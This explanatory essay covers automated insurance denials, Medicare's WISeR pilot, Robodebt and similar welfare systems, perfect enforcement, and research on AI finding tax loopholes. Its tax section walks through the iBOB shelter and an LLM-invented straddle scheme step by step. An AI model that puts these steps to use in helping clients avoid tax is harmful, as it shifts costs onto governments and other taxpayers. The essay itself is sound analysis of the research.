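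PxDx is a list of rules that a computer applies, which makes it an algorithm in the ordinary sense, though not a statistical model or an LLM. Cigna (2025) denied in court that it is an "algorithm". In March 2025 a federal judge in California dismissed part of a lawsuit over the system. As Courthouse News reported, he let some plaintiffs pursue claims that Cigna breached its duties to plan members and competed unfairly, because its own rules required a doctor to assess medical need. By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, according to the two sides' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). They proposed March 2027 as the end of arguments over whether the case can cover everyone affected. An earlier order set the trial for November 2027, more than four years after the lawsuit began.

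### UnitedHealth's prediction

nH Predict is a statistical tool from naviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth. It compares a patient leaving hospital with a database of about six million others and estimates how many days of further care, such as rehabilitation in a nursing home, the patient should need. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, tells the story of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days, and his family paid for care themselves for nearly a year, until he died.

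According to internal documents that Potter cites, naviHealth set a target for 2023 to keep patients' stays within 1% of the predicted number of days. Employees who missed it risked discipline. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. People heal at different speeds, so even an excellent forecast of the average stay will be wrong by more than that for most patients. The target therefore pushed staff to treat the prediction as an instruction, and it penalised those best placed to notice that a particular patient was recovering slowly.

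Lokken's family and others sued in November 2023. Their complaint alleges that patients won about 90% of appeals against these denials but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. The first number covers only denials that were appealed, though many news stories have wrongly called it a "90% error rate". Out of 10,000 denials, these figures would mean 20 appeals and 18 reversals. Nobody would have checked the other 9,980, and people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal.

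*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, provides better evidence. It found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for such care rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, after the company adopted naviHealth's services and nH Predict. The comparison probably exaggerates the software's effect, since insurers temporarily relaxed many of their checks early in the pandemic. It also can't separate the effect of the predictions from that of the targets and staff that came with them.

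UnitedHealth's subsidiary Optum says that nH Predict only supports care planning and that qualified doctors decide what is medically necessary. The judge dismissed several claims because federal Medicare rules override them. The two surviving contract claims depend on whether UnitedHealth kept its promise that clinical staff and doctors would make the decisions. ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit* describes a March 2026 court order requiring the company to hand over documents going back as far as 2017, including projected savings and employees' performance reviews. In August the two sides were still arguing over evidence and a late defence, according to the *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026). Humana, which also used nH Predict, faces a similar lawsuit.

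### How many people appeal

Medicare Advantage insurers made nearly 50 million prior authorisation decisions in 2023 and denied 3.2 million requests, or about 6%. Patients and doctors appealed about 12% of the denials, Potter reports, and insurers reversed more than 80% of those. Nobody appealed the other 2.8 million or so. The next table applies the earlier arithmetic to these figures, assuming that appealed denials are worth as much on average as the others.

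| | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeed | Denied value the insurer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, 2023 | 12% | just over 80% | about 90% |
| PxDx, Cigna's estimate | 5% | unknown | at least 95% |
| nH Predict, as alleged | 0.2% | 90% | 99.8% |

These figures show that reversals cost insurers little. Even if patients had won every appeal, Medicare Advantage insurers would have kept 88% of the money. The figures don't show how many denials were wrong, because an insurer may reverse a decision after the doctor sends a missing document.

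### Medicare pays companies to refuse

In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, extended prior authorisation to more of traditional Medicare. Its six-year pilot, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model (WISeR), covers more than a dozen services, including steroid injections for back pain and some knee operations, in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Each state has one technology company handling requests, and CMS encourages these companies to use AI. Axios' *Medicare's prior authorization has doctors on edge* (2025) explains that doctors can skip the request but face a review afterwards if they do.

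The contractors receive a share of the money that Medicare saves when a request does not lead to a paid claim. By contrast, the regional companies that normally process Medicare claims are reimbursed for the cost of their reviews. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) describes two safeguards that CMS added. A clinician must review every denial, and a contractor loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal.

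Suppose a contractor's share is 10%. It earns $100 for refusing a $1,000 procedure and nothing for approving it. If an appeal succeeds, the contractor loses the $100, which leaves it no worse off than if it had approved the request, apart from the cost of handling the case. CMS also lowers the pay of contractors with poor scores for accuracy and speed, but only by 5–10%, according to records the digital-rights group EFF obtained by suing the agency. With the worst score, the contractor in this example would still earn at least $90 from the refusal.

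The same records show that two contractors denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. One of them, Virtix Health, denied more than it approved. CMS says contractors should answer within 72 hours, but one request waited 83 days. Ohio's contractor, Innovaccer, warned before the launch that its software was unfinished and that it would have to approve every request automatically until the software was ready. Several contractors blamed their problems on the rushed start, and the records support their account of the timing.

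CMS did act quickly. Between January and March it sent warning letters to four of the six contractors about backlogs, missing paperwork or questionable denials, and threatened to withhold Innovaccer's pay. But the public saw these letters only in October, and only because of the lawsuit.

Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett published the first study of the pilot's effects in October 2026. They used electronic health records to compare the six states with the rest of the country before and after the launch. Steroid injections fell by 15% relative to the trend elsewhere, and the other targeted services fell by about 20%. Use of services that CMS had planned to include but then left out did not change significantly, so the pilot probably caused the declines.

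The effect on injections shrank from about 21% in the first quarter to 9% in the second, according to the University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use*. Doctors may have learned what the contractors wanted to see, or the contractors may have fixed their early problems. It's unclear from the study whether patients missed useless treatments or necessary ones. The study also compares prior authorisation with almost no prior authorisation, so it doesn't show what AI adds to human review.

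Congress has not settled the pilot's future. In June a House committee voted to cut off the pilot's funding, but its bill stalled. In July the Senate voted 50–46 against taking up a repeal. The temporary spending law that left the pilot running expires on 11 December.

### The case for refusing

Doctors in traditional Medicare earn money from every procedure they perform, so their incentive is the opposite of insurers'. CMS cites an estimate that about a quarter of American health spending is waste. Some of that waste also hurts patients, because an operation that does no good can still cause an infection. Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, argues that requiring prior authorisation for elective procedures without clear evidence of benefit can save money and protect patients from harm. He accepts that it also causes a lot of friction.

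AI can also make approvals faster. *Medicare advantage becoming a disadvantage with use of artificial intelligence* (Raza, Gerke and colleagues, 2026) lists rapid access to treatment as a possible benefit, but also notes reports of wrongful denials. Speed matters more now that most public-sector health plans must answer urgent requests within 72 hours and other requests within seven days (Undark, 2026). Insurers have also promised to require prior authorisation for fewer services.

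Patients could get most of the benefit of faster decisions without automated refusals, though. Software could approve the easy cases at once and send every doubtful one to a doctor with time to read the file, so each refusal would still take a doctor's time. CMS has taken a step in this direction by exempting doctors whose requests are nearly always approved. National Law Review's *Willy Wonka and WISeR* (2026) puts the threshold at a 90% approval rate, while Virtix Health's *WISeR Model* (2026) puts it at 80%. Either threshold will be hard to reach in Texas, where only 62% of requests were approved at first, according to early data.

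### Do laws requiring a doctor help?

Several states now require a person to make the final decision. Since January 2025, California's Physicians Make Decisions Act has allowed only doctors and other qualified professionals, not software, to make denials based on medical necessity. An Arizona law that took effect in July 2026 requires a medical director to review each such denial individually and use independent judgement.

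These laws don't protect many of the people discussed in this section. Federal law largely prevents states from regulating Medicare Advantage and plans in which the employer pays the medical bills. Those employer plans cover most workers who get insurance through their jobs. WISeR is a federal programme with its own rules.

Even where such a law applies, a doctor's signature may be weak evidence of a real review. Many states already required doctors to review medical denials when Cigna's doctors were signing 50 denials in ten seconds. Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that rubber-stamping would make it difficult to comply with the state's rules. Earlier evidence also suggests that human reviewers rarely overrule software when they are short of time. Arizona's wording is better because it describes the review as well as who must sign. A regulator could test compliance by asking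 for the time spent per case, which Cigna's spreadsheets recorded.

### When patients and hospitals automate too

An LLM can turn a denial letter, a medical record and the insurer's published policy into an appeal within minutes. Claimable, an American start-up that writes appeals with AI, has reported that about 80% of them succeed. But Medicare Advantage insurers reverse more than 80% of the denials that people appeal, so Claimable's figure doesn't show that AI writes better appeals. A convincing test would be to give the tool to a random half of people with denials and compare how many in each group eventually got their treatment paid for.

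AI's main effect is more likely to be on how many people appeal. In the earlier example, the insurer spends $0.50 on a review and $100 on an appeal. If AI raises the share of denials that patients appeal from 10% to 60%, and 80% of appeals still succeed, the smallest claim worth denying rises from about $11 to about $116, so denying many small claims would no longer save the insurer money. The success rate would probably fall as people with weaker cases appealed, but the smallest claim worth denying would still rise.

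The insurer can respond by automating its review of appeals. If an appeal then costs it $1 to process, the threshold drops to about $2. AI-written appeals therefore protect patients best where the law requires the insurer to pay for a careful human or independent review.

Automation on both sides can also raise total costs while making each step cheaper. If patients appeal 100 of 1,000 denials and each appeal costs the insurer $100, the insurer spends $10,000. If AI cuts the cost of an appeal to $20 but patients file 600, the insurer spends $12,000. Hospitals also have costs, and they gain more from such tools than a patient with one denied claim because they submit thousands of claims. A mild version of this may already be happening under WISeR. In a spring 2026 survey, hospitals in Washington reported hiring staff for the paperwork, and Barnett suggests that doctors are adapting rapidly.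 He questions whether the extra work is justified if it makes "relatively little change in who gets care", according to Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026).

### Saving money through paperwork

Any organisation that owes people money can save some of it by making the money hard to claim. The same incentive applies to warranties, mail-in rebates, compensation for delayed flights and unemployment benefits. Political scientists use the term "administrative burden" for the time, effort and stress of claiming something one is entitled to, and an organisation can profit from this burden without having intended it.

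In 2018 Arkansas began requiring some adults on Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes, to report 80 hours a month of work or similar activity. About 18,000 people lost their insurance within months. Benjamin Sommers and colleagues surveyed low-income adults in Arkansas and three other states for *Medicaid Work Requirements* (2019). They found no rise in employment, and more than 95% of the people the policy targeted already met the requirement or should have been exempt. Many had never heard of the rule or found the reporting confusing, and at first the state accepted reports only through a website. A state could check its own wage records so that many people wouldn't have to report, but it also saves money when people lose coverage for failing to report.

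## What happens when governments automate enforcement?

Arkansas saved money whenever someone failed to file a report, and Australia's government ran a debt-collection scheme on much the same principle. From 2015 to 2019, the scheme, known as Robodebt, compared the earnings that benefit recipients had declared with those their employers had reported to the tax office. Recipients who couldn't explain a difference could end up owing the government thousands of dollars.

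### How Robodebt created false debts

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but employers could report one total for the tax year. Robodebt spread that total evenly over the fortnights, a method called income averaging.

Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then loses her job and lives on benefits for the second half. She declares everything correctly. The software divides A$26,000 by 26 and assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the benefit is A$550 a fortnight and shrinks by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$150 in that fortnight.

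| Per fortnight | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged earnings | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | A$0 | A$550 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | not claimed | A$125 |
| False overpayment | A$0 | A$425 |

Over 13 fortnights the false overpayment comes to A$5,525, and the scheme's 10% penalty raises it to about A$6,078. Averaging also understated her earnings in the first half of the year, but she wasn't claiming anything then, so the two errors don't cancel out.

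Income averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount all year, but many people on benefits don't. *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, an article in *The Conversation* by an expert who reported to the later public inquiry, points out that averaging works especially badly for students because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

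### A savings target without the staff

The government announced the scheme in its 2015 budget, in a package that was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years. Most of the savings were to come from matching incomes, and the plan called for 866,857 reviews covering three past tax years. In 2023, a Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, reported on what followed. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, from the legal blog barnoldlaw (2023), reproduces much of the commission's overview.

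Until then, officers had reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those that looked most likely to contain an overpayment. An officer would check the file, contact the recipient and, if necessary, ask the employer exactly what it had paid. At 20,000 files a year, the planned reviews would have taken 43 years, so the savings depended on doing without the officers. After the full launch in September 2016, the department sent 20,000 notices a week.

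The department also reversed the burden of proof. Recipients had to disprove the averaged figure, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had since gone out of business. Staff left the compliance team's phone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online.

In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people had made contact, so officials could have predicted that many debts would rest on averages alone. By late January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, 76% of those who had gone through the online system. Some of them had replied and confirmed that the annual total was correct, but nobody had warned them that the software would then average it.

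A mismatch between two records was a reasonable proxy for an overpayment in the most suspicious files. Officials assumed it also indicated an overpayment in hundreds of thousands of less suspicious files, a good example of extremal Goodhart. The commission thought earlier reviews had probably already found most of the overpaid money.

### Five years of warnings

In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers in the social services department warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to cabinet the following March didn't mention averaging, and it said that no new legislation was needed.

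By January 2017, news outlets were widely reporting obviously false debts and a young man's suicide. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, asked whether the scheme was legal. Officials gave him a false explanation, and he reported that the scheme's rules reflected the law. Ministers then cited his report as proof that all the critics were wrong.

Meanwhile, members of an appeals tribunal ruled in several cases that an average could not prove a debt. The department corrected those cases but kept using averages, which was easier because the tribunal didn't publish rulings at that level. In August 2018 a private law firm drafted advice that the method was not permissible, but nobody had the draft finalised or acted on it. The government did not stop relying solely on averages to raise debts until November 2019, after two people had brought cases in the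 Federal Court and the Solicitor-General had advised that averages were not enough.

Many people objected to Robodebt. Eureka Street's *Robodebt anatomy of a scandal* reports that frontline staff were among them. But a clerk's objection matters most when the institution needs the clerk to act, and the Robodebt letters went out despite the staff's objections.

In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Justice Beach (2026) found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The government later agreed to refund or cancel the debts. A first settlement in 2021 added about A$112 million, and a second, which Beach approved in June 2026, provides another A$475 million in compensation. After the litigation funder takes its commission, the roughly 125,000 registered claimants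 will get an average of about A$3,500 each.

SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the scheme's cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. That is roughly the sum of the unlawful debts and both settlements, so much of the "cost" is money the government never had a right to. The scheme still lost A$565 million by a narrower measure, which Eureka Street takes from the Royal Commission's report.

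The Royal Commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", and referred six people to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission. The agency's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found serious corrupt conduct by two of them, both senior officials. One misled colleagues preparing the cabinet proposal, and the other misled the Ombudsman. The report found no corrupt conduct by the other four, including former prime minister Scott Morrison.

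### Michigan and the Netherlands

Michigan's MiDAS system decided whether people who had claimed unemployment benefits had committed fraud. Between late 2013 and mid-2015 it flagged 53,633 cases, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The state reviewed about 22,000 of these cases, all decided by the software without human involvement, and found that 93% of the rulings were wrong. The penalty for fraud was four times the amount in dispute.

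Staff had taken some part in the remaining cases. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency still reversed 47.5% of the first 14,454 of these that it checked, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Human involvement seems to have roughly halved the error rate, though the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways.

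In 72% of those reversals, the agency had averaged someone's wages over a whole quarter, so staff were relying on much the same faulty calculation as Robodebt. A reversal didn't always prove innocence, because the agency dropped these cases unless the employer could supply weekly figures, and employers often didn't cooperate. Michigan stopped the automatic rulings in August 2015 but began replacing the system only in 2022, at a cost of $78 million, according to a letter by the agency's director, Dale (2023).

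Human officials did much more of the harm in the Netherlands. Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) describes how the tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud between 2004 and 2019 and ordered them to repay everything they had received, sometimes over tiny mistakes. Officials read the law so strictly that a parent who received €10,000 for childcare but couldn't prove she had paid the last €500 of her own share would owe the full €10,000. The country's highest administrative court accepted this reading until October 2019.

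A risk model helped the Dutch tax office select applications for checking, and the office treated dual nationality as a risk factor. According to a parliamentary report quoted by the Associated Press, an investigation could also begin with "an administrative error without malicious intent". But a person then decided what to do. In testimony reported in NL Times' *Dutch gov't severely criticized in parliamentary hearings on benefits scandal* (2023), a witness told a later inquiry that "they were not automated decisions" and that "someone purposefully made that decision."

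The Dutch National Ombudsman had been warning about the harsh fraud policy since 2010. A committee of the Dutch House of Representatives (2024) blamed all three branches of government, including the courts, for failing to see that citizens were being treated unjustly.

### What did automation add?

| | Robodebt | MiDAS | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job of the software | Match records, average income, raise debts | Match records, rule on fraud | Help choose whom to check |
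| Human decision in a typical case | None | None in about 22,000 cases | Yes |
| Main fault in the rule | Averaging over a year | Averaging over a quarter | Full repayment for small mistakes |
| Time until it stopped | Over four years | Nearly two years | Over a decade |

Most of the Dutch harm would probably have happened without the software, since the repayment rule would have ruined whichever parents officials picked. Australia's averaging would also have been unlawful if people had done it. In 2015, staff ran a manual version of the scheme that raised debts from tax data when nobody replied, but they couldn't have processed hundreds of thousands of people by hand. Automation made it possible to apply a bad rule on that scale and removed the officer who might have phoned an employer, but people set the savings target and misled the Ombudsman.

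These systems were much simpler than modern AI. Robodebt's central calculation was a division that a clerk could do on paper. The Dutch risk model learned from past cases, but it couldn't read a letter from a parent. A current LLM might have prevented many of the Australian debts, because it could have determined from a recipient's file that she had no job in the months in question. However, it would also have found much less debt, and the government had already budgeted for the savings.

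### Enforcement with newer AI

The Australian state of Queensland uses AI cameras to catch drivers who hold a phone or don't wear a seatbelt. The state's Audit Office reported in 2025 that the system had made about 208 million assessments the year before. The software discarded 98.7% of them, people checked the remaining 2.7 million or so, and about 114,000 fines followed, or about 4% of the cases people checked. Engineers can set a filter loosely when they know that people will check the results, so the other 96% shouldn't all be counted as errors. But if a government removed the checkers to save money and left the filter unchanged, most of its fines would be ones that a checker would have rejected.

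Human reviewers make mistakes too. In 2023 a Dutch driver, Tim Hansen, got a €380 fine for using a phone when he was only scratching his head. A person had looked at the photo and confirmed the offence.

Welfare offices have had less success. In Britain, the *Guardian* reported in 2024 that about two-thirds of the housing benefit claims an algorithm had flagged as high-risk over three years were correct. Officials had needlessly investigated roughly 200,000 people. Flags that are right a third of the time may still be much better than picking claims at random. They also only started a review, whereas Robodebt turned unexplained mismatches into debts.

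According to a 2025 article by *MIT Technology Review* and its partners, Amsterdam spent years developing Smart Check, a model meant to select welfare applications for investigation more fairly than caseworkers did. The first version wrongly flagged immigrants more often than others, so the developers adjusted the training data. In a live trial in 2023, the model was biased against Dutch nationals and women instead. Amsterdam dropped the model, which also flagged more people than the city had hoped and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved a closer look.

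Amsterdam compared its software with people doing the same job, defined success in advance, and ended the trial when the software failed. Australia launched Robodebt nationally without properly evaluating its pilot.

### When every violation counts

Even software that never made a mistake could change a law's effects. Under perfect enforcement, the authorities detect and punish every violation. Many laws date from a time when this was impossible, and legislators could set high penalties because few offenders would receive them.

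In *Crime and Punishment* (1968), the economist Gary Becker treated the expected penalty as the chance of being caught multiplied by the punishment. If the police catch one speeding trip in 1,000 and the fine is $200, a commuter who drives slightly too fast on 400 trips a year can expect to pay $80 a year. If cameras catch every trip, she owes $80,000 under the same law. To keep the expected penalty the same, the government would have to cut the fine to 20 cents.

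In reality she would slow down, which is the purpose of a speed limit. Perfect enforcement is much easier to defend when people can obey a rule by trying. But people with irregular shifts can hardly avoid small errors in what they report to a benefits agency, because their pay periods don't match the agency's fortnightly reporting periods. If the agency penalises every error, it is largely punishing them for having irregular work.

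Old thresholds also start to affect more people. In Britain, people can't get Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, if they have more than £16,000 in savings. The government carried this limit over from older benefits and hasn't raised it since 2006, so inflation has made it considerably stricter. A 2025 law allows the government to make banks identify accounts that seem to break such rules. Because detection will take little effort, the government will now enforce the limit against people whom no official would have checked.

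It isn't obvious what perfect enforcement would mean. In the experiment reported in *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, 52 programmers each wrote software to enforce speed limits on the same hour-long commute. Although the data were precise, the results ranged from no tickets to a ticket for every sensor reading above the limit. Someone has to decide whether a minute of speeding is one offence or sixty, and in this experiment programmers without legal training made that decision.

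The best argument for even enforcement is that uneven enforcement is often unfair. Xu, Levinson and colleagues (2024) compared the racial makeup of drivers on Chicago roads with that of drivers fined by speed cameras or stopped by police. On roads where half the drivers were Black, Black drivers received about 54% of the camera fines but accounted for about 70% of the police stops. Automated enforcement also prevents officers from letting friends off with a warning. A government that wants to be lenient could write leniency into the rules, for instance by waiving the fine for a first offence, so that everyone gets it.

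Strict enforcement may also push legislators to repair bad laws. In his 1869 inaugural address, Ulysses Grant said he knew no method of getting bad laws repealed "so effective as their stringent execution". Whether it works seems to depend on who suffers. Ontario banned speed cameras in November 2025 after drivers complained, even though researchers in Toronto had found that cameras near schools caused a 45% drop in the share of drivers who were speeding. Dutch parents lived for more than a decade under a rule that was far worse. Drivers are numerous and vote, while people accused of benefit fraud have few allies. Legislators may therefore respond fastest where enforcement is least harmful.

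### Safeguards

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, with a clear way to request a review, a plain explanation of how each system works, and published rules and algorithms that outside experts can examine. It also proposed a body to audit such systems. Some of its other recommendations, such as pausing debt collection while someone disputes the debt and restoring a six-year limit on recovering old debts, would help whether or not a computer is involved. The government accepted all of the recommendations at least in principle, according to Services Australia, the agency that now pays benefits. From 10 December 2026, Australian privacy law will require organisations to disclose in their privacy policies when computers use personal data to make decisions that significantly affect people.

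The European Union's AI Act goes further on paper. It classes many systems for deciding on benefits, policing and migration as high-risk. Their developers will have to manage risks, test accuracy, keep logs and make human oversight possible, and public bodies that use them will have to assess the effects on people's rights. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment adopted this year postponed them. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the dates are now:

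- 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as benefits and law enforcement
- 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into products that other safety laws already regulate.

One reason for the delay is that the technical standards aren't ready. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management. To Vima's *EU delays high-risk AI rules to 2027 after tech pushback* also points to pressure from large technology firms. Raposo (2026) thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the amendment mostly gave Brussels more time.

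The Act would probably not have covered Robodebt. Its definition of AI excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, such as Robodebt's rule of dividing a year's income by 26.

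## Can AI find legal and tax loopholes faster than they are closed?

A public agency could exploit that definition by writing its software's rules by hand only to escape the AI Act's duties. This would be a loophole, which here means any conduct that follows the wording of a law but defeats its purpose.

Tax law is an obvious place to look for loopholes because it is long and detailed, and a successful scheme saves money. Tax avoidance reduces a tax bill legally, often through a loophole, while evasion does so illegally. The two can be hard to tell apart until a court has ruled, because a chain of transactions may look lawful at every step and still be unlawful as a whole. Arbitrage between jurisdictions means moving profits or activities to wherever the rules are most favourable.

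### Laws as software

The security expert Bruce Schneier argued in the Belfer Center's *The Coming AI Hackers* (2021) that AI could search laws for flaws much as it searches software. Schneier compares the tax code to a computer program because it takes a year's financial information and produces an amount owed. Like any large program, it has bugs. A mistake in the 2017 US tax law gave the families of dead soldiers surprise bills of $10,000 or more. Nobody could profit from that mistake, but other bugs let people cut their taxes, and thousands of lawyers and accountants make a living looking for them. US tax statutes run to about 2,600 pages, and regulations and rulings bring the total to about 70,000, far more than anyone can check for unexpected interactions.

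Schneier's argument implies four steps:

1. Encode the rules in a form that a computer can process.
2. Search through combinations of transactions for ones that reduce the tax.
3. Test each combination against the rules and use the result to guide the search.
4. Exploit whatever works.

He expected the first step to be the hardest, because ambiguous terms don't translate well into code. In 2021 he thought this difficulty would keep tax lawyers employed for the foreseeable future. LLMs have since made it less of an obstacle, because they can work directly with the text of a law, including its ambiguities.

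### Breeding tax schemes

One early system, described in *Detecting tax evasion* (Hemberg, Rosen and colleagues, 2016), encoded the rules by hand and was meant to anticipate new schemes instead of reacting to them. The paper illustrates the problem with a tax shelter called BOSS. After the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) changed its audits to detect BOSS, promoters came up with a variant, "Son of BOSS", that the new audits missed.

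The program STEALTH covers part of the law on partnerships. Its developers tested it on a known tax scheme called iBOB, which depends on "basis", roughly what the law treats as the cost of an asset. When someone sells an asset, the taxable gain is the price minus the basis.

In one example, Mr Jones owns nearly all of a company that owns nearly all of a partnership, which owns a hotel worth $200. Before selling the hotel, he has a family trust he controls buy the company's share of the partnership with a $198 promissory note that the trust never intends to honour. Under partnership law, the trust can then choose to raise its basis in the hotel to what it supposedly paid.

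| | Ordinary sale | Sale after iBOB |
|---|---|---|
| Jones's share of the price | $198 | $198 |
| His share of the basis | $119 | $198 |
| Taxable gain | $79 | $0 |

STEALTH looks for such schemes with a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on evolution. It starts with 100 random sequences of transactions, keeps the best-scoring ones, and combines and randomly alters them to produce the next generation. At the same time, it evolves 100 audit score sheets. Each sheet divides a fixed number of points among suspicious features, such as paying with a promissory note or trading with a company the taxpayer already owns. The total is fixed because auditors have limited time, so watching one feature more closely means watching another less.

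A scheme's score is the tax loss it creates, multiplied by one minus its audit score. For example, a scheme with a $100 tax loss and an audit score of 0.3 scores 70. The audit sheet gets the opposite score, −70, so when either population's scores rise, the other's fall.

Hemberg and colleagues ran the search 100 times, for 100 generations each. The search found the iBOB tax shelter in 34% of runs when no audit sheet could detect it, but the shelter never took hold when the sheets could. In a third experiment, every sheet had to ignore one feature, and the schemes and audit sheets adapted to each other in cycles. New schemes spread quickly, and the audit sheets took longer to catch up. The researchers designed that experiment to produce cycles, though, so it is weak evidence about how real tax shelters behave.

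STEALTH also found a version of iBOB in a longer chain of partnerships, and it did not select a similar-looking purchase that saved no tax. But the researchers had supplied the hotel, the trust and the promissory note, so the search only had to combine them.

### Searching across borders

*Can AI expose tax loopholes?* (Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles, 2025) applies a similar idea to arbitrage between countries. Its test case is the "Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich", which multinational companies used from about 2000 to 2020 to avoid billions of dollars in tax.

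The program starts with an American company that owns a patent. It can add subsidiaries in other countries, license the patent from one company to another, or transfer the patent once. Revenue in each country is fixed, so every complete structure earns the same before tax. If the tax rules treated all structures alike, profits after tax would be about the same too.

The researchers sorted thousands of structures by profit after tax and found sharp steps, which suggested that the structures above each step used a different scheme. In the most profitable group, two provisions of Dutch tax law each appeared about 2.9 times per structure, compared with 0.6 times or less in the other groups. A second program then found that the best structures shared the core of the Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich, in which an Irish company managed from Bermuda licensed the patent to a Dutch company, which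 licensed it to the other companies.

As with STEALTH, the researchers already knew the answer and had chosen which laws to encode. Comparing profits is still useful because an official could do it without knowing what scheme to look for. The main obstacle was translating laws into code, which even the larger language models of early 2025 did not do reliably enough.

### Asking a language model

Andrew Blair-Stanek, Nils Holzenberger and Benjamin Van Durme proposed "Shelter Check", an AI system that would read tax law directly and find tax-avoidance schemes before accountants and lawyers do. *OpenAI Cribbed Our Tax Example, But Can GPT-4 Really Do Tax?* (2023) explains that such a system first needs models that can reason about statutes. The team had built a test of this ability, called SARA, which OpenAI later used in presenting GPT-4. By 2025, leading models did well on self-contained legal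 tests of this kind.

Real schemes are harder. Tax experts wrote out 36 known American schemes step by step for *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025), with the relevant law and an explanation of why each might work. Each scheme took at least nine hours of expert time, and many such experts charge over $1,000 an hour. They also wrote a version of each scheme with one step changed so that it clearly failed.

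The researchers then asked models whether each scheme was potentially viable, without showing them the explanation.

| Model | Real schemes judged viable | Sabotaged schemes judged viable |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 35 of 36 | 12 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 35 of 36 | 20 of 36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34 of 36 | 14 of 36 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 36 of 36 | 31 of 36 |

The models recognised nearly all the real schemes but also approved far too many of the broken ones. When filling in a single missing step, even the best model was exactly right only slightly more than half the time.

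In the hardest test, o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had to invent a whole scheme from the relevant law, some background facts and a goal. An expert judged that 11 of o1-preview's 36 schemes and 7 of Claude's would work. All the models tested are now well out of date, so the scores are better read as a minimum for what current models can do.

One of o1-preview's schemes appears to be new. It uses a common trust fund, which passes its gains and losses on to its participants, and a straddle, a pair of investments in which one side loses what the other gains. Suppose a taxpayer owns 90% of the fund and the straddle produces a loss of $100 and a gain of $100:

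1. The fund sells the losing side, and the taxpayer claims $90 of the loss.
2. The other participants put in more money, which reduces the taxpayer's share to 10%.
3. Later in the same tax year, the fund sells the winning side, and the taxpayer reports only $10 of the gain.

The taxpayer now has a net loss of $80 to set against other income, although the straddle as a whole lost nothing. The others have a net gain of $80, so the group saves tax only if the others pay a lower rate than the taxpayer.

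Blair-Stanek and colleagues searched court decisions and IRS documents and found no earlier example of the strategy. To their knowledge, this was the first time an LLM had invented a tax strategy. The discovery came from an experiment. Together with the two rediscovered schemes, it shows that AI can find loopholes, but not that taxpayers have used AI-found loopholes at scale or that such use has cost any government money. Evidence of real use would be hard to get, because advisers and their clients guard their plans closely.

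The researchers released only 5 of the 36 schemes, partly to keep the rest from people who want to help taxpayers avoid tax. That won't hinder a large accounting firm, which has plenty of its own schemes to test a model on.

### When the rule is a test

Companies can also follow a rule's wording too closely when a regulator judges them by a test. In the best-known case, which went well beyond a loophole, Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that it had installed software in 11 million diesel vehicles to deceive emissions tests. The software detected when a car was being tested and only then turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Scientists at West Virginia University exposed the difference by measuring emissions during ordinary driving. The scandal has cost Volkswagen more than €32 billion in fines and compensation,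 according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Bilprodusenter vant første runde i stor diesel-rettssak*.

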